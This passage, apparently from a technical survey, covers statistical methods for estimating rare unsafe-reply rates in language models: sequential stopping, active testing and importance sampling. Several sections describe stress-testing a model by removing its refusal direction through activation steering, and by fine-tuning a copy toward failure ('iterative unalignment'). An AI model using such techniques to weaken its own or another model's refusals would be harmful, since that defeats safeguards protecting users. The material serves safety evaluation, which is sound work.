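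Hoeffding's inequality requires far fewer extra samples when failures are common. Mohandas tested a limit of 40%, with at most 40 samples per question. At that limit, the formula requires 17 clean replies to pass a question, while an exact fixed-size test requires 6. Mohandas reports that easy questions all passed after an average of 9.3 samples, which is hard to reconcile with the formula's minimum of 17. In *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (2020), sequences that estimate the variance from the data do better than Hoeffding's when the variance is low and slightly worse when it is high.

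### Sampling until enough failures appear

A tester who wants an estimate can fix the number of failures in advance and let the number of rollouts vary. With direct sampling, planning for a given relative error requires knowing the failure probability p. If the tester instead stops at the k-th failure, the relative error is about 1/√k whatever p is, and the test takes k/p rollouts on average. A relative error of 10% requires 100 failures, or about 10,000 rollouts if p is 1%. *Comparing tail forecasts* (2026) states the same principle for predictions of extreme values in its subtitle: "the number of exceedances is the sample size".

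Dividing k by the total number of rollouts N gives an estimate that is too high on average, because the tester always stops on a failure. The corrected estimate, (k − 1)/(N − 1), is right on average. The correction hardly matters for k = 100 but is essential for small k. If p is 10⁻⁵ and the tester stops at the first failure and reports 1/N, the average estimate is more than eleven times the true rate.

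If the true failure rate is 10⁻⁵, a budget of 10,000 rollouts will usually run out before the first failure, let alone the hundredth. The tester then cannot estimate the rate to the planned precision. If the limit on rollouts was fixed beforehand, the ordinary exact bound for the number of failures observed is still valid.

### Sequential evaluation of language models

Several groups applied these tools to language models in 2026, mostly to measure ordinary accuracy. *CELEUS* (2026) estimates a model's accuracy on a large fixed pool of questions. A smaller model predicts the scores, the tester obtains true labels for selected questions, and a correction for the selection probabilities keeps the estimate unbiased. Testing stops when an anytime-valid interval is no wider than five percentage points.

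| Test set | Labels with standard bets | With the CELEUS interval but random selection | With full CELEUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 6,889 | 3,844 | 3,156 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 8,144 | 5,110 | 3,242 |
| AG News (news topics) | 15,336 | 8,298 | 5,840 |

Full CELEUS needs 54% to 62% fewer labels than standard bets, and most of that reduction remains when the tester selects questions at random. In a separate simulation, the intervals CELEUS gave at stopping missed the true value 2.1% of the time. Cer-Eval, an earlier method that also chooses when to stop, has a nominal error rate of 5%, but its intervals missed the true value 16.1% of the time.

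These savings don't carry over to rare failures. An interval 0.05 wide is 500 times a threshold of 10⁻⁴. Even labelling the whole pool would leave the interval too wide, because CELEUS adds a margin for the difference between the pool and the wider population. On these three test sets the margin is between 0.004 and 0.006 on each side, at least forty times the threshold. The method needs fewer labels but still queries the target model on every question in the pool, because its selection rule uses all the answers.

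*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) also measures accuracy on a fixed set of questions, using earlier models' records to predict which ones a new model will get right. It compares a betting method with one based on likelihood ratios, and tests several ways of choosing the next question. The experiments use simulated models and target widths between 0.05 and 0.15. No selection rule was best in every case, and simple random selection was often competitive. The betting method did much worse when it concentrated on supposedly informative questions than when it selected at random, even though the simulation gave it the true probability of a correct answer to each question. When some questions have a very small chance of selection, the method has to bet cautiously, so evidence accumulates more slowly. The paper reports no overall percentage saved and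 does not test rare failures.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability that the next run will show a kind of failure not yet seen. This is closer to a safety team's concerns, because a developer can fix or plan for failure modes that testing has revealed. The probability falls during the test as the developer discovers new modes. Li and colleagues start a new bet at every round and combine the bets with fixed weights, because a single bet placed at the start would carry its early losses for the rest of the test. On recorded sessions with coding agents, their bound was tighter than one based on the Good–Turing estimator, the classic method for estimating the chance of meeting an unseen species. If no failure has appeared, any failure would be of a new kind, so their method needs at least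 as many clean runs as an ordinary test of p.

### Stopping when the estimate looks stable

Some testers stop without any such calculation, once the estimate has settled. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, sends each prompt to a model many times and counts unsafe, incoherent or wrongly compliant replies. Broadwater found that beyond about 20 to 50 samples per prompt, more samples reduced the uncertainty only slowly, and that testers could stop when the estimates stabilised. In the calibration runs, 5.5% to 7.6% of replies failed. At such rates, a few dozen samples from each of many prompts contain plenty of failures, so the rule is a reasonable way to compare models.

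For a rare failure, the estimate is stable from the beginning because it starts at zero and stays there. A prompt with an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁵ will produce 50 clean replies 99.95% of the time, and one with a probability of 10⁻⁹ will do so practically always. Even a prompt with a 1% failure rate has a 61% chance of producing 50 clean replies. The exact upper bound after those 50 replies is 5.8%, which is 5,800 times the rate in the running example.

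Calculating a standard error from the data doesn't solve the problem. The usual formula, with the observed failure rate in place of p, gives zero when no failures have occurred. A tester who stops once the standard error is small enough will therefore stop at the first opportunity if no failures have occurred by then.

### How much early stopping saves

The number of rollouts saved by stopping early depends mostly on how often the model fails. In Wald's test with q = 10⁻⁴ and p₁ = 10⁻⁵, two failures early in the test are enough to reject the model, so the test stops after about 200 rollouts on average for a model that fails 1% of the time and about 2,000 for one that fails 0.1% of the time. A tester who only wants to know whether the model can complete a clean run can stop even sooner, at the first failure.

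The sequential test saves fewer rollouts on a moderately safe model. If p is 10⁻⁵, a fixed-size test that allows two failures in about 63,000 rollouts will certify the model 97% of the time. The 90% bet certifies it eventually, after 44,700 rollouts on average, or 29% fewer. If p is 10⁻⁶, however, the simple clean test passes the model 97% of the time with 29,956 rollouts, while the bet needs 34,200 on average, or 14% more.

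If a rule certifies that p is below q after n clean rollouts, it will also certify a model whose failure probability is exactly q whenever that model produces n clean rollouts. To keep such mistakes to 5%, n must be at least as large as in the fixed-size clean test. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result for agents that must pass a series of milestones. The general version gives the same minimum n for one milestone and one attempt, even if the tester adapts the test to earlier results or stops at random.

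A tester with only 10,000 rollouts therefore can't certify a failure rate below 10⁻⁴, no matter when they stop. Even if all 10,000 are clean, the gambler in the worked example has turned one unit into only 2.5, and certification requires 20.

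## Choosing which cases to test

A test that samples from ordinary traffic, or gives every kind of request the same number of queries, uses most of its budget on prompts the model handles safely. Advocates of active testing would use more queries on prompts where failure looks likely or the outcome is most uncertain, then correct the estimate for the uneven sampling. Their best argument is that testers usually have information that random sampling doesn't use, such as records of earlier models, red-team reports and the wording of the prompts themselves.

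### Strata and Neyman allocation

The oldest version of this idea is stratified sampling. The tester divides the prompts into groups called strata, such as topics, and works out the share of traffic W_h that falls in each stratum h. After running n_h rollouts in that stratum and counting k_h failures, the tester adds up the results:

estimate of p = Σ W_h × (k_h / n_h).

The estimate weights each stratum by its share of traffic, so it is right on average however the tester divides the budget, as long as every stratum gets at least one rollout. The division does affect the variance, which is Σ W_h² p_h(1 − p_h)/n_h, where W_h is stratum h's share of traffic, p_h is its failure probability, and n_h is its number of rollouts.

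In 1934 the statistician Jerzy Neyman popularised the division that makes this variance smallest:

n_h ∝ W_h σ_h, where σ_h = √(p_h(1 − p_h)).

Here σ_h is the standard deviation of a single label in the stratum. For rare failures it is close to √p_h, so if two strata receive equal traffic and failures are 100 times as common in one, that stratum should get ten times as many rollouts. But the rule requires the failure rates the tester is trying to estimate.

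### A thousand cells, ten of them risky

Suppose a tester divides a model's traffic into 1,000 cells of equal weight. The model fails at a rate of 10⁻³ in ten of them and never fails in the other 990, so the overall failure probability p is 10⁻⁵. If the tester spreads 10,000 rollouts evenly, each cell gets ten. The ten risky cells get 100 in total, so the expected number of failures is 0.1.

A tester who suspects the right ten cells and spends half the budget, 5,000 rollouts, on them can expect five failures, a rate of 0.001. Those cells carry 1% of the traffic, so the estimated overall failure rate is 0.01 × 0.001, or 10⁻⁵, which matches the true rate.

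| Rollouts on the ten risky cells | Expected failures | Relative error | Upper bound on the other 99% if no failures occur there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (even grid) | 0.1 | 316% | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 5,000 | 5 | 45% | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 9,000 | 9 | 33% | 3.0 × 10⁻³ |
| 10,000 | 10 | 32% | none |

This improves the estimate but not the guarantee. The other 990 cells, which carry 99% of the traffic, now get 5,000 rollouts instead of 9,900, so if none of those rollouts fail, the upper bound on the failure rate there is about twice as high. Neyman's rule would give no rollouts to cells that never fail, as in the last row, because their σ_h is zero.

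The best way to divide the budget also depends on failure rates that are far too low to measure with it. If the 990 cells failed once in a million rollouts instead of never, they would raise p by only 10%, but Neyman's rule would allocate them 76% of the budget.

### Active testing

Strata treat all the prompts in a group alike. Active testing gives each prompt its own chance of selection. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, designed the method for classifiers whose test labels are expensive, and it works as follows:

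1. The tester collects a pool of N inputs from the distribution of interest, without labels.
2. A surrogate predicts the target model's loss on each input. The loss is a number for how badly the model did, which for a safety failure can simply be 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.
3. The tester converts the predictions into acquisition probabilities, so that an input with twice the predicted loss is twice as likely to be the next one tested.
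4. The tester draws one input with those probabilities, obtains its label and removes it from the pool.
5. The tester retrains the surrogate on the new label if that is affordable, and repeats until the budget of M labels runs out.

The plain average of the M losses is too high, because the method picks inputs that are harder than usual. Kossen and colleagues correct it with the levelled unbiased risk estimator, or LURE, which Sebastian Farquhar, Yarin Gal and Tom Rainforth had derived for training data:

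estimate = (1/M) Σ v_m ℓ_m,

v_m = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1) q_m) − 1].

ℓ_m is the loss on the m-th input tested, and q_m is the probability the tester had of drawing that input from the N − m + 1 that remained. If the tester draws evenly, q_m is 1/(N − m + 1), the bracket is zero and the weight v_m is 1. When M is much smaller than N, an input drawn at twice the even probability gets a weight of about one half, and one drawn at a fifth of it gets a weight of about five. The weighted average is unbiased for any choice of probabilities that gives every remaining input some chance of being drawn.

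The ideal acquisition probability is proportional to the loss. Suppose the tester knew every loss ℓ, with average μ, and drew a single input with probability q = ℓ/(Nμ). With M = 1, the weight reduces to 1/(Nq), or μ/ℓ. Multiplying this by the loss gives μ whichever input was drawn, so one label would give the exact average. In practice the losses are unknown and the tester relies on a surrogate, but the closer the surrogate comes to the true losses, the smaller the variance.

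A language model's replies to the same prompt vary, so the best probability of choosing a prompt is instead proportional to the square root of the prompt's elicitation probability. This follows from a general result in *Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant and Rubinstein, 2020). Neyman's rule has the same square root.

Kossen and colleagues tested image classifiers and matched the precision of random sampling with about a quarter of the labels on simpler image sets and about half on a harder one. Results depended heavily on the surrogate. In one test, choosing images by the target network's own uncertainty did worse than random sampling. A random forest, a much simpler model, was the best surrogate on the same task because its mistakes differed from the network's.

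Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2022) proposed a biased alternative in *Active Surrogate Estimators*. The tester uses the labels only to improve the surrogate, then averages the surrogate's predicted losses over the whole pool. This avoids a weakness of LURE, where a badly chosen probability early in the test leaves a bad weight in the final estimate. The tester can also pick inputs by any rule, without a random draw. However, any error in the surrogate directly affects the estimate, so if the surrogate predicts no failures anywhere, the estimated failure rate will be zero.

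### Results on language models and other systems

*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to models that classify text, such as film reviews and financial news. The surrogate is a language model with a few labelled examples in its prompt, and it is never retrained. With budgets of 1 to 400 labels, LURE reduced the estimation error by a median of 32% compared with random sampling. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters could guide the testing of a target with 70 billion. It could also be used to choose inputs without any predictions from the target, which matters when each rollout uses up part of the budget. Active surrogate estimators mostly did much worse with this kind of fixed surrogate.

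One test went wrong because of bad labels. Among the 45 film reviews on which the target seemed most badly mistaken, 75% had the wrong label, and removing the most suspicious reviews fixed the problem. A method that favours surprising cases will also favour mislabelled ones.

Berrada and colleagues also estimate the error from a single run by repeatedly resampling the weighted losses and measuring how much their average varies. This estimate worked well in most of their experiments, but like the ordinary standard error, it is zero when no failure has appeared.

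Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) returned to stratified sampling in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*. A smaller model answers each exam question ten times, and the tester groups the questions by how much those answers disagree in meaning. The tester then uses the smaller model's consistency in place of the unknown σ_h in Neyman's rule. With 70 labels, this method reduced the mean squared error by up to 28% compared with random sampling. On average over four benchmarks, it matched the precision of random sampling with 22.9% fewer labels.

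In the same experiments, LURE did not beat random sampling on any of the four benchmarks. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the weights, which become large whenever the small model is confident about a question that is hard for the target. This result is consistent with that of Berrada and colleagues, whose models chose from a short list of labels, whereas Liu and colleagues' models wrote free text. But it suggests that the correction is unreliable when the surrogate is poor.

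Strata are safer partly because Liu and colleagues shift so little of the budget between them. They add a constant of 0.75 to each stratum's estimated standard deviation, which can't itself exceed 0.5, so the rule favours one question over another by a factor of at most about 1.7. In the thousand-cell example, this would give the risky cells at most about 170 of the 10,000 rollouts, far fewer than the 5,000 that made the difference there.

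Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, use cheap predictions in the estimate as well as in the choice of inputs. They replace each loss ℓ by

ℓ − λ(ℓ̃ − R̃),

where ℓ̃ is the loss that a cheap predictor implies for that input, R̃ is the average of ℓ̃ over the pool, and λ sets the strength of the correction. The bracket averages zero over the pool, so for a fixed λ the estimate stays right on average. If the predictions follow the real losses, the corrected values vary less. With the best λ, the variance falls by a factor of 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the uncorrected estimate and the correction term. With budgets of up to 500 labels, the method generally beat both random sampling and LURE, but the experiments covered tables of numerical data and images, not language models.

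The correction barely reduces the variance for rare failures unless the predictor is very precise. Suppose the predictor flags half of all failures, but only 1% of the prompts it flags fail. With random selection, ρ² is then about 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005, so the variance falls by only 0.5%. The same predictor would still be very useful for choosing cases, because 5,000 rollouts on flagged prompts would produce about 50 failures, even if p were 10⁻⁵ overall.

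*ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports the largest reduction in samples. Its surrogate uses other models' results on the same questions to predict the new model's score on each one, with a measure of uncertainty. The tester picks the question that will most reduce uncertainty about the average score. This took 8 to 65 times fewer samples than the alternatives to get within one percentage point of the true error rate. Using badly matched models could raise the estimate's error up to a hundredfold, so the method filters the earlier models by their similarity to the new one.

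One percentage point is a thousand times the failure rate in the running example, so an estimate of zero made without running any tests would be well within that margin.

| Source | Quantity estimated | Labels | Were the errors or events rare? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berrada and colleagues | Average loss on text classification | 1–400 | No |
| Liu and colleagues | Average error on exam and image questions | 70 in the main comparison | No |
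| Ashouritaklimi and colleagues | Average loss on numerical tables and images | Up to 500 | No |
| Huang and colleagues | Average error on reasoning and safety-labelling tasks | About 1% of each benchmark in the main comparison | No |
| Marchant and Rubinstein | Accuracy measures for classifiers | 2,000 in the main comparison | Yes, down to about 1 in 3,400 |

### Sampling suspicious prompts more deeply

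A developer who wants to fix failures may care more about which prompts cause them than about their overall rate. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) study which prompts should get extra rollouts. They gave two small models 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark based on regulations and company policies. Each model answered every prompt five times, and then 150 times in a separate run.

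| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe replies, 5 per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe replies, 150 per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with an unsafe reply in 5 | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with an unsafe reply in 150 | 1,554 | 290 |

Five replies per prompt were enough to estimate the overall failure rate. Extra replies barely changed the estimate but revealed hundreds more prompts that could produce a failure. For Qwen, 790 of the 4,923 prompts with no failures in the five-reply run produced at least one in the longer run.

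Broadwater and Broadwater then trained a classifier on the results of the short run to rank those apparently clean prompts by their wording and meaning. For Qwen, 40.8% of the prompts in the top tenth of the ranking failed in the long run, compared with 16.0% of all the clean prompts, a ratio of 2.54. For Gemma, the ratio was 1.87. Much of this came from similarity to prompts that had already failed, since ranking Qwen's prompts by that similarity gave a ratio of 2.40.

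The ranking helps a developer find failures, but a low rank does not show that a prompt is safe. About three quarters of Qwen's hidden failures and four fifths of Gemma's lay outside the top tenth. The judge also disagreed with a human on 20% of 200 replies.

Like a red team's success rate, the 40.8% applies to prompts chosen because they looked risky, not to ordinary use. Weighting can't turn the follow-up results into an estimate for all the clean prompts, because the prompts below the cut-off had no chance of being selected. A tester who wants both to find failures and to estimate how often they occur has to choose some of the low-ranked prompts at random.

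### When the surrogate has seen no failures

Marchant and Rubinstein provide the best evidence that choosing cases can work for rare events. In one task, they evaluated a program that matches product listings from two shops. Only about one in 3,400 of the 676,267 pairs was a true match, so 2,000 random labels would contain 0.6 matches on average. Their method draws likely matches more often, weights the results and updates the probabilities as labels arrive. They measured the F1 score, which combines the share of true matches the program finds with the share of its claimed matches that are correct. After 2,000 labels, their method had the lowest or joint-lowest error on six of seven datasets. On a dataset with about one match per thousand pairs, the squared error from random sampling was at least ten times that of the methods that favoured likely matches.

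These methods succeeded because the program being tested already gave each pair a score, and the scores were a good guide to which pairs matched. When the scores were accurate, a fixed sampling plan did about as well as an adaptive one. Ordinary stratified sampling, which allocated labels to each stratum in proportion to its size, was nearly as bad as random sampling on the rarest events. So besides dividing the cases into groups, the tester has to put most of the budget into the right group.

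A safety tester rarely has such a score. Suppose the top-ranked tenth of prompts holds a quarter of the total failure probability, roughly the concentration that Broadwater and Broadwater found for Qwen's hidden failures. At p = 10⁻⁵, using half of 10,000 rollouts on that tenth would raise the expected number of failures only from 0.1 to 0.17.

Even that ranking required examples of failures for training. The short AIRBench run contained 28,470 replies. If the failure rate had been 10⁻⁵, the run would have had a 75% chance of containing no failures, which would have left the classifier without examples for distinguishing risky prompts from safe ones. A tester without any observed failures can train the surrogate on milder failures, other models' failures or expert guesses. In each case, the tester assumes that the rare failure occurs on the same kinds of prompt as the ones already known.

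If that assumption is wrong, the corrected estimate is still right on average but nearly useless in any one test. Suppose the tester in the thousand-cell example spends half the budget on the wrong ten cells. The cells that do fail then get about 50 rollouts in total, which produce 0.05 failures on average. About 95% of such tests find no failures and give an estimate of zero for p. In most of the others, one failure occurs in a cell the tester didn't suspect, and its weight makes the estimate 2 × 10⁻⁴, twenty times the true rate.

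Kossen and colleagues saw the same weakness in an image classifier. For some images, the loss estimated from the classifier's own confidence was too low by orders of magnitude. They caught most of these mistakes by using a group of differently trained networks. They also kept each input's chance of selection above about a fifth of its chance under uniform sampling, which limits the weight of any one label to about five. This stops one label from dominating the estimate, but it doesn't make an unexpected failure more likely to be sampled. If all the failures are among inputs at that minimum, 10,000 rollouts at p = 10⁻⁵ will produce 0.02 failures on average, compared with 0.1 from random sampling.

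The test results will usually not reveal whether the surrogate is right, because the cells it ignores produce no failures if it is right and, about 95% of the time, none even if it is wrong. It is therefore more honest to report both an estimate of the suspected cells' contribution to p and an upper bound on the contribution of all other cells than to report a single number. In the example where the tester suspects the right cells, the estimate would be about 10⁻⁵ and the upper bound about 6 × 10⁻⁴.

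## Sampling from a less safe distribution and reweighting

Active testing changes which prompts the tester sends, but the target model still writes every reply. If even the riskiest prompt produces a failure only once in 100,000 replies, a tester with 10,000 rollouts will probably see none. The tester can use importance sampling to make failures more common, by drawing replies from a proposal distribution, such as a copy of the model with its refusals weakened. Each failure is then weighted by the target's probability of producing that reply divided by the copy's, which the tester can calculate exactly from the two models' token probabilities.

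### Why the discount is exact

Let P(x) be the probability that the target model writes reply x, and let h(x) be 1 if the judge labels x a failure and 0 otherwise. The failure probability p is the sum of P(x)h(x) over all possible replies. Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(x), the probability of the same reply under the proposal, leaves the sum unchanged:

p = Σ P(x) h(x) = Σ Q(x) × [P(x)/Q(x)] × h(x).

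The right-hand side is an average over replies drawn from Q. The tester can therefore draw n replies from the proposal and compute

estimate of p = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) h(xᵢ), where w(x) = P(x)/Q(x).

The ratio w(x) is the importance weight. A failure that the proposal produces 10,000 times as often as the target counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. The estimate is right on average if the proposal can produce every failure the target can. If it misses some, the estimate is too low on average by their total probability under the target.

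In the running example p is 10⁻⁵. Suppose a proposal makes every failure 10,000 times as likely, so that 10% of its replies fail. Then 1,000 rollouts contain about 100 failures, each with a weight of 10⁻⁴, and the estimate is 100 × 10⁻⁴ / 1,000, or 10⁻⁵. Only the number of failures varies from test to test, so the relative error is

√((1 − 0.1)/(1,000 × 0.1)) ≈ 9.5%.

Direct sampling would need about 11 million rollouts for the same precision.

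The best possible proposal would produce nothing but failures, in the same proportions as the target model does:

Q*(x) = P(x)h(x)/p.

Every reply drawn from Q* is a failure with weight p, so a single rollout would give p exactly. But the formula for Q* contains p, which the tester is trying to estimate. Drawing from Q* also means drawing from the target's own failures, and the obvious way to do that, sampling the target until it fails, takes an average of 1/p rollouts per failure.

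Sampling from Q* token by token is no easier. It requires multiplying the target's probability for each possible next token by the factor by which that token changes the chance of eventual failure. Before the first token, that chance is p, the quantity being estimated. After it, calculating the chance exactly means covering every possible continuation. GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, can produce about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token sequences (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026, *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*). Practical methods therefore use a proposal that resembles Q* but is easy to sample from.

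### Unequal weights and effective sample size

A real proposal doesn't raise every failure by the same factor. Yang and colleagues separate the two sources of error that result:

(relative error)² = (1/n) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r].

Here r is the share of the proposal's replies that fail, and D is the variance of the failures' weights divided by the square of their mean. A good proposal has a high r and a low D, but pushing a model harder towards failure tends to raise both.

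Suppose that two kinds of failure each account for half of p in the running example, and that the proposal makes one kind 19,000 times as common and the other 1,000 times as common. The proposal's overall failure rate is still 10%, but the relative error from 1,000 rollouts rises from 9.5% to 23%. Reducing the error to 9.5% again would take nearly six times as many rollouts.

Testers summarise this loss with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted samples that would be as informative as the weighted ones in hand:

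effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w².

If the sum covers only the failures and their weights are equal, the formula gives the number of failures. In the example, a typical test has 95 failures of the first kind and 5 of the second, and the formula gives 19. The relative error is about 1/√19, or 23%, as before.

The effective sample size depends only on the failures that were sampled. If the five failures of the second kind had not appeared, it would have risen from 19 to 95, while the estimate would have fallen to half the true rate. So although a low value is a reliable warning, a high value doesn't show that the proposal covers every important failure.

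Long replies make unequal weights much worse, because the weight of a reply is a product with one factor for each token:

w(x) = Π P(xₜ | earlier tokens) / Q(xₜ | earlier tokens).

Small differences between the two models therefore compound over a response. Suppose the ratio of their token probabilities varies by about 10% from token to token, independently. A thousand failures of 10 tokens each then give about as much precision as 905 equally weighted ones. That number falls to 368 at 100 tokens and to 7 at 500 tokens. At 500 tokens, the typical weight is about 8% of the average weight, so most tests give an estimate that is far too low, and an occasional test gives one that is far too high.

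### Learning from weaker agents

Machine-learning researchers used importance sampling to measure rare failures before they applied it to language models. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tested agents trained by trial and error in two simulators. In one, agents drove a car and failed if they hit a wall. In the other, they controlled a humanoid body and failed if it fell over. Each run used a random track shape for the car or a random initial pose for the humanoid. After fewer than 300,000 training runs, the median humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 runs.

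The proposal distribution here changes the starting conditions but not the agent. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network on records of the agent's training to predict which starting conditions were likely to lead to failure. The agent had failed far more often early in training, so the records contained many failures, and collecting them required no extra runs.

To find a failure, they drew a batch of random starting conditions, ran the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. To estimate p, they drew starting conditions at random and kept each with probability √f(x), where f(x) is the predicted chance of failure. They then ran the agent on those they kept and weighted each failure in proportion to 1/√f(x). As in active testing, the square root appears because the same starting condition can end in either success or failure.

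| Task | Runs with random testing | Runs with the predictor | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find one failure, driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198-fold |
| Find one failure, humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100-fold |
| Estimate p, driving | 11,000 | 750 | 14-fold |
| Estimate p, humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34-fold |

The figures for finding a failure are medians over five agents. The figures for estimating p are the number of runs needed for the estimate to fall within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time. Estimation gains much less than search because it has to include every kind of failure that contributes much to p, while a search can stop at the easiest one.

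The estimates are credible because Uesato and colleagues also measured the true rates, using 5 million random runs for driving and 20 million for the humanoid. If the predictor had overlooked a common type of failure, the comparison would have exposed it. The method also helped them choose between agents. Of 50 versions of the humanoid agent, 36 never failed under random testing, so they could not be ranked that way. With the predictor, they picked a version more than three times as reliable.

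This approach depends on weak and strong agents failing in related ways. The predictor can greatly overestimate the strong agent's risk and still work if it ranks the starting conditions correctly, because its overall scale doesn't matter. Failures that occur only in the finished agent would be missing from the training records. As a safeguard, Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside and using their result if they reveal several failures. The combination then never needs more than about twice as many tests as random testing alone.

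### The cross-entropy method

Engineers who validate aircraft systems and self-driving cars had other ways to build a proposal. One of the main ones is the cross-entropy method, which Corso and colleagues describe:

1. The tester chooses a family of proposals with adjustable settings, such as normal distributions with different means.
2. The tester draws samples from the current proposal and keeps the failures.
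3. The tester weights each failure by P(x)/Q(x) and finds the settings under which the weighted failures are most probable.
4. The tester repeats the process with the new settings.

The weighted failures stand in for a sample from the ideal proposal Q*, so each round should bring the settings closer to the best available in the family. (Cross-entropy is the measure of mismatch that step 3 minimises.)

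If no sample fails in step 2, step 3 has no failures to use. The usual remedy is to loosen the definition of failure temporarily. A tester studying aircraft collisions might begin by counting the closest 10% of encounters as failures, then tighten the threshold in each round. This requires a score that shows how close each run came to failing. Uesato and colleagues rejected the method because their failure signal was only yes or no.

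Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) also had only yes-or-no results in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*. They tested a neural network that finds the runway in camera images, as part of the evidence for certifying an autonomous cargo aircraft with the US aviation regulator. They fitted a surrogate model to the network's successes and failures at different approach angles and distances, and used it to decide what to test next.

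However, for a system that always gives the same output for the same input, Moss and colleagues take the final estimate from the surrogate's predictions on a grid of 250,000 points. Like active surrogate estimators, this approach gives up the exact correction that makes importance sampling attractive. A dense grid is practical for two variables, but not for the wording of a prompt.

### Steering a language model towards failure

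Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to the replies to one fixed prompt to estimate that prompt's elicitation probability. Their proposal distribution is the target model with altered activations. They average the activations produced by 128 harmful requests and by 128 harmless ones, then subtract one average from the other to get a direction associated with refusing. As the model generates a reply, they remove part of each activation along that direction, which makes the model more likely to comply.

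Removing all of it would produce the most failures but also the greatest mismatch with the target distribution. Two further adjustments limit extreme weights.

One way to limit the importance weights is to use a proposal that averages the steered model's and the target's probabilities at each token, with a share α for the target. A token's probability under the proposal is then at least α times its probability under the target, so no single token can multiply the weight by more than 1/α. This limit is loose over many tokens. With α at one half, ten tokens can still multiply the weight by up to 1,024.

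The other adjustment is to switch models partway through the reply. The proposal generates the first few tokens, and the unmodified target generates the rest. After the switch, the two probabilities are identical, so each later token contributes a factor of exactly 1 to the weight, however long the reply is. This works best if the opening words largely determine what follows, as they seem to in an example from Angell and colleagues. When asked how to make a fake passport, Llama-3.1-8B began its refusal with "I can't provide information" and its harmful reply with "I can provide you with general information".

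Angell and colleagues choose the remaining three settings (the strength of the steering, the share α and the switching point) with a version of the cross-entropy method. They generate replies under many random combinations of settings, then calculate how probable the weighted failures would be under each combination on a grid. Scoring an existing reply under new settings takes one pass through the model, so they don't have to generate new replies for each combination on the grid. They use a tenth of the prompts for this step, then apply the chosen proposal to all the prompts.

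They tested the method on the same five models and 313 harmful requests as in their repeated-sampling experiment. For most requests, 1,000 replies from the proposal gave about the same estimate as 10,000 from the target. Overall, they report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and could estimate probabilities of about 10⁻⁴ with 500 replies. At that rate, direct sampling would have only a 5% chance of finding a failure in 500 replies.

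They also measured two milder faults, flattery and made-up facts, with 20 leading questions for each. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was greater for flattery, the rarer fault.

The comparison is less precise at the lowest rates. At a rate of 10⁻⁴, the 10,000 direct samples contain one failure on average, and a single failure is consistent with any rate from about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.6 × 10⁻⁴. Angell and colleagues also left out requests for which direct sampling found no failures. Their results support the method well at rates of 10⁻³ and above, and to within roughly an order of magnitude near 10⁻⁴. Below that, they had nothing to check the estimates against. For these rarer failures, the gain may be larger than 10 to 20 times, or the method may work less well.

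Each estimate covers a single prompt, so a tester would have to repeat the process for a sample of prompts and average the results to estimate the failure rate over a month of traffic. If a few rare prompts cause most of the failures, the tester also needs a proposal distribution over prompts, such as those that Wu and Hilton or Kim and colleagues use.

### Training a proposal without any failures

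The selection step used by Angell and colleagues needs some failures to learn from. Even a steered model may not produce any if the event has a probability of one in a billion. Yang and colleagues designed iterative unalignment for this case. They retrain a copy of the target model to produce the event, using small changes to its weights, and use the copy as the proposal.

Training has to start before any failure has appeared, so a yes-or-no label gives no guidance. Yang and colleagues use a surrogate score instead, which is a formula that rises smoothly as the event becomes more likely. If the event is that a reply contains a certain word, for example, the score is the average log-probability the model gives to that word at every position. It can improve even while the word never appears. Training then proceeds as follows:

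1. The current proposal writes 128 replies.
2. The tester computes the surrogate score for each reply and subtracts λ times a penalty. The penalty measures how far the proposal's token probabilities have moved from the target's, added up over the reply.
3. The tester adjusts the proposal's weights to raise the result.
4. The tester raises λ if the effective sample size is too low a share of the batch, and lowers λ if it is higher than necessary.
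5. After 300 rounds, the tester stops training, draws fresh replies and computes the ordinary importance-sampling estimate.

In step 4, the tester uses the effective sample size of the whole batch until a tenth of the replies are failures, and then uses the effective sample size among those failures. When Yang and colleagues used a fixed λ that was too small, the proposal concentrated on a few easy ways of producing the event, and the estimates were far too low. The event stayed rare when λ was too large.

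Penalizing D, the inequality of the weights, would be more direct because D determines the error. But the largest contributions to D come from failures that the proposal rarely produces, so a batch of 128 replies usually misses them. Yang and colleagues' penalty is easier to measure because it depends mainly on replies the proposal produces often, but it can't restore a type of failure that the surrogate score has ignored.

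The surrogate score has no role in the final estimate. A poor score makes the estimate noisier, but doesn't change its average.

### Checking estimates down to one in a billion

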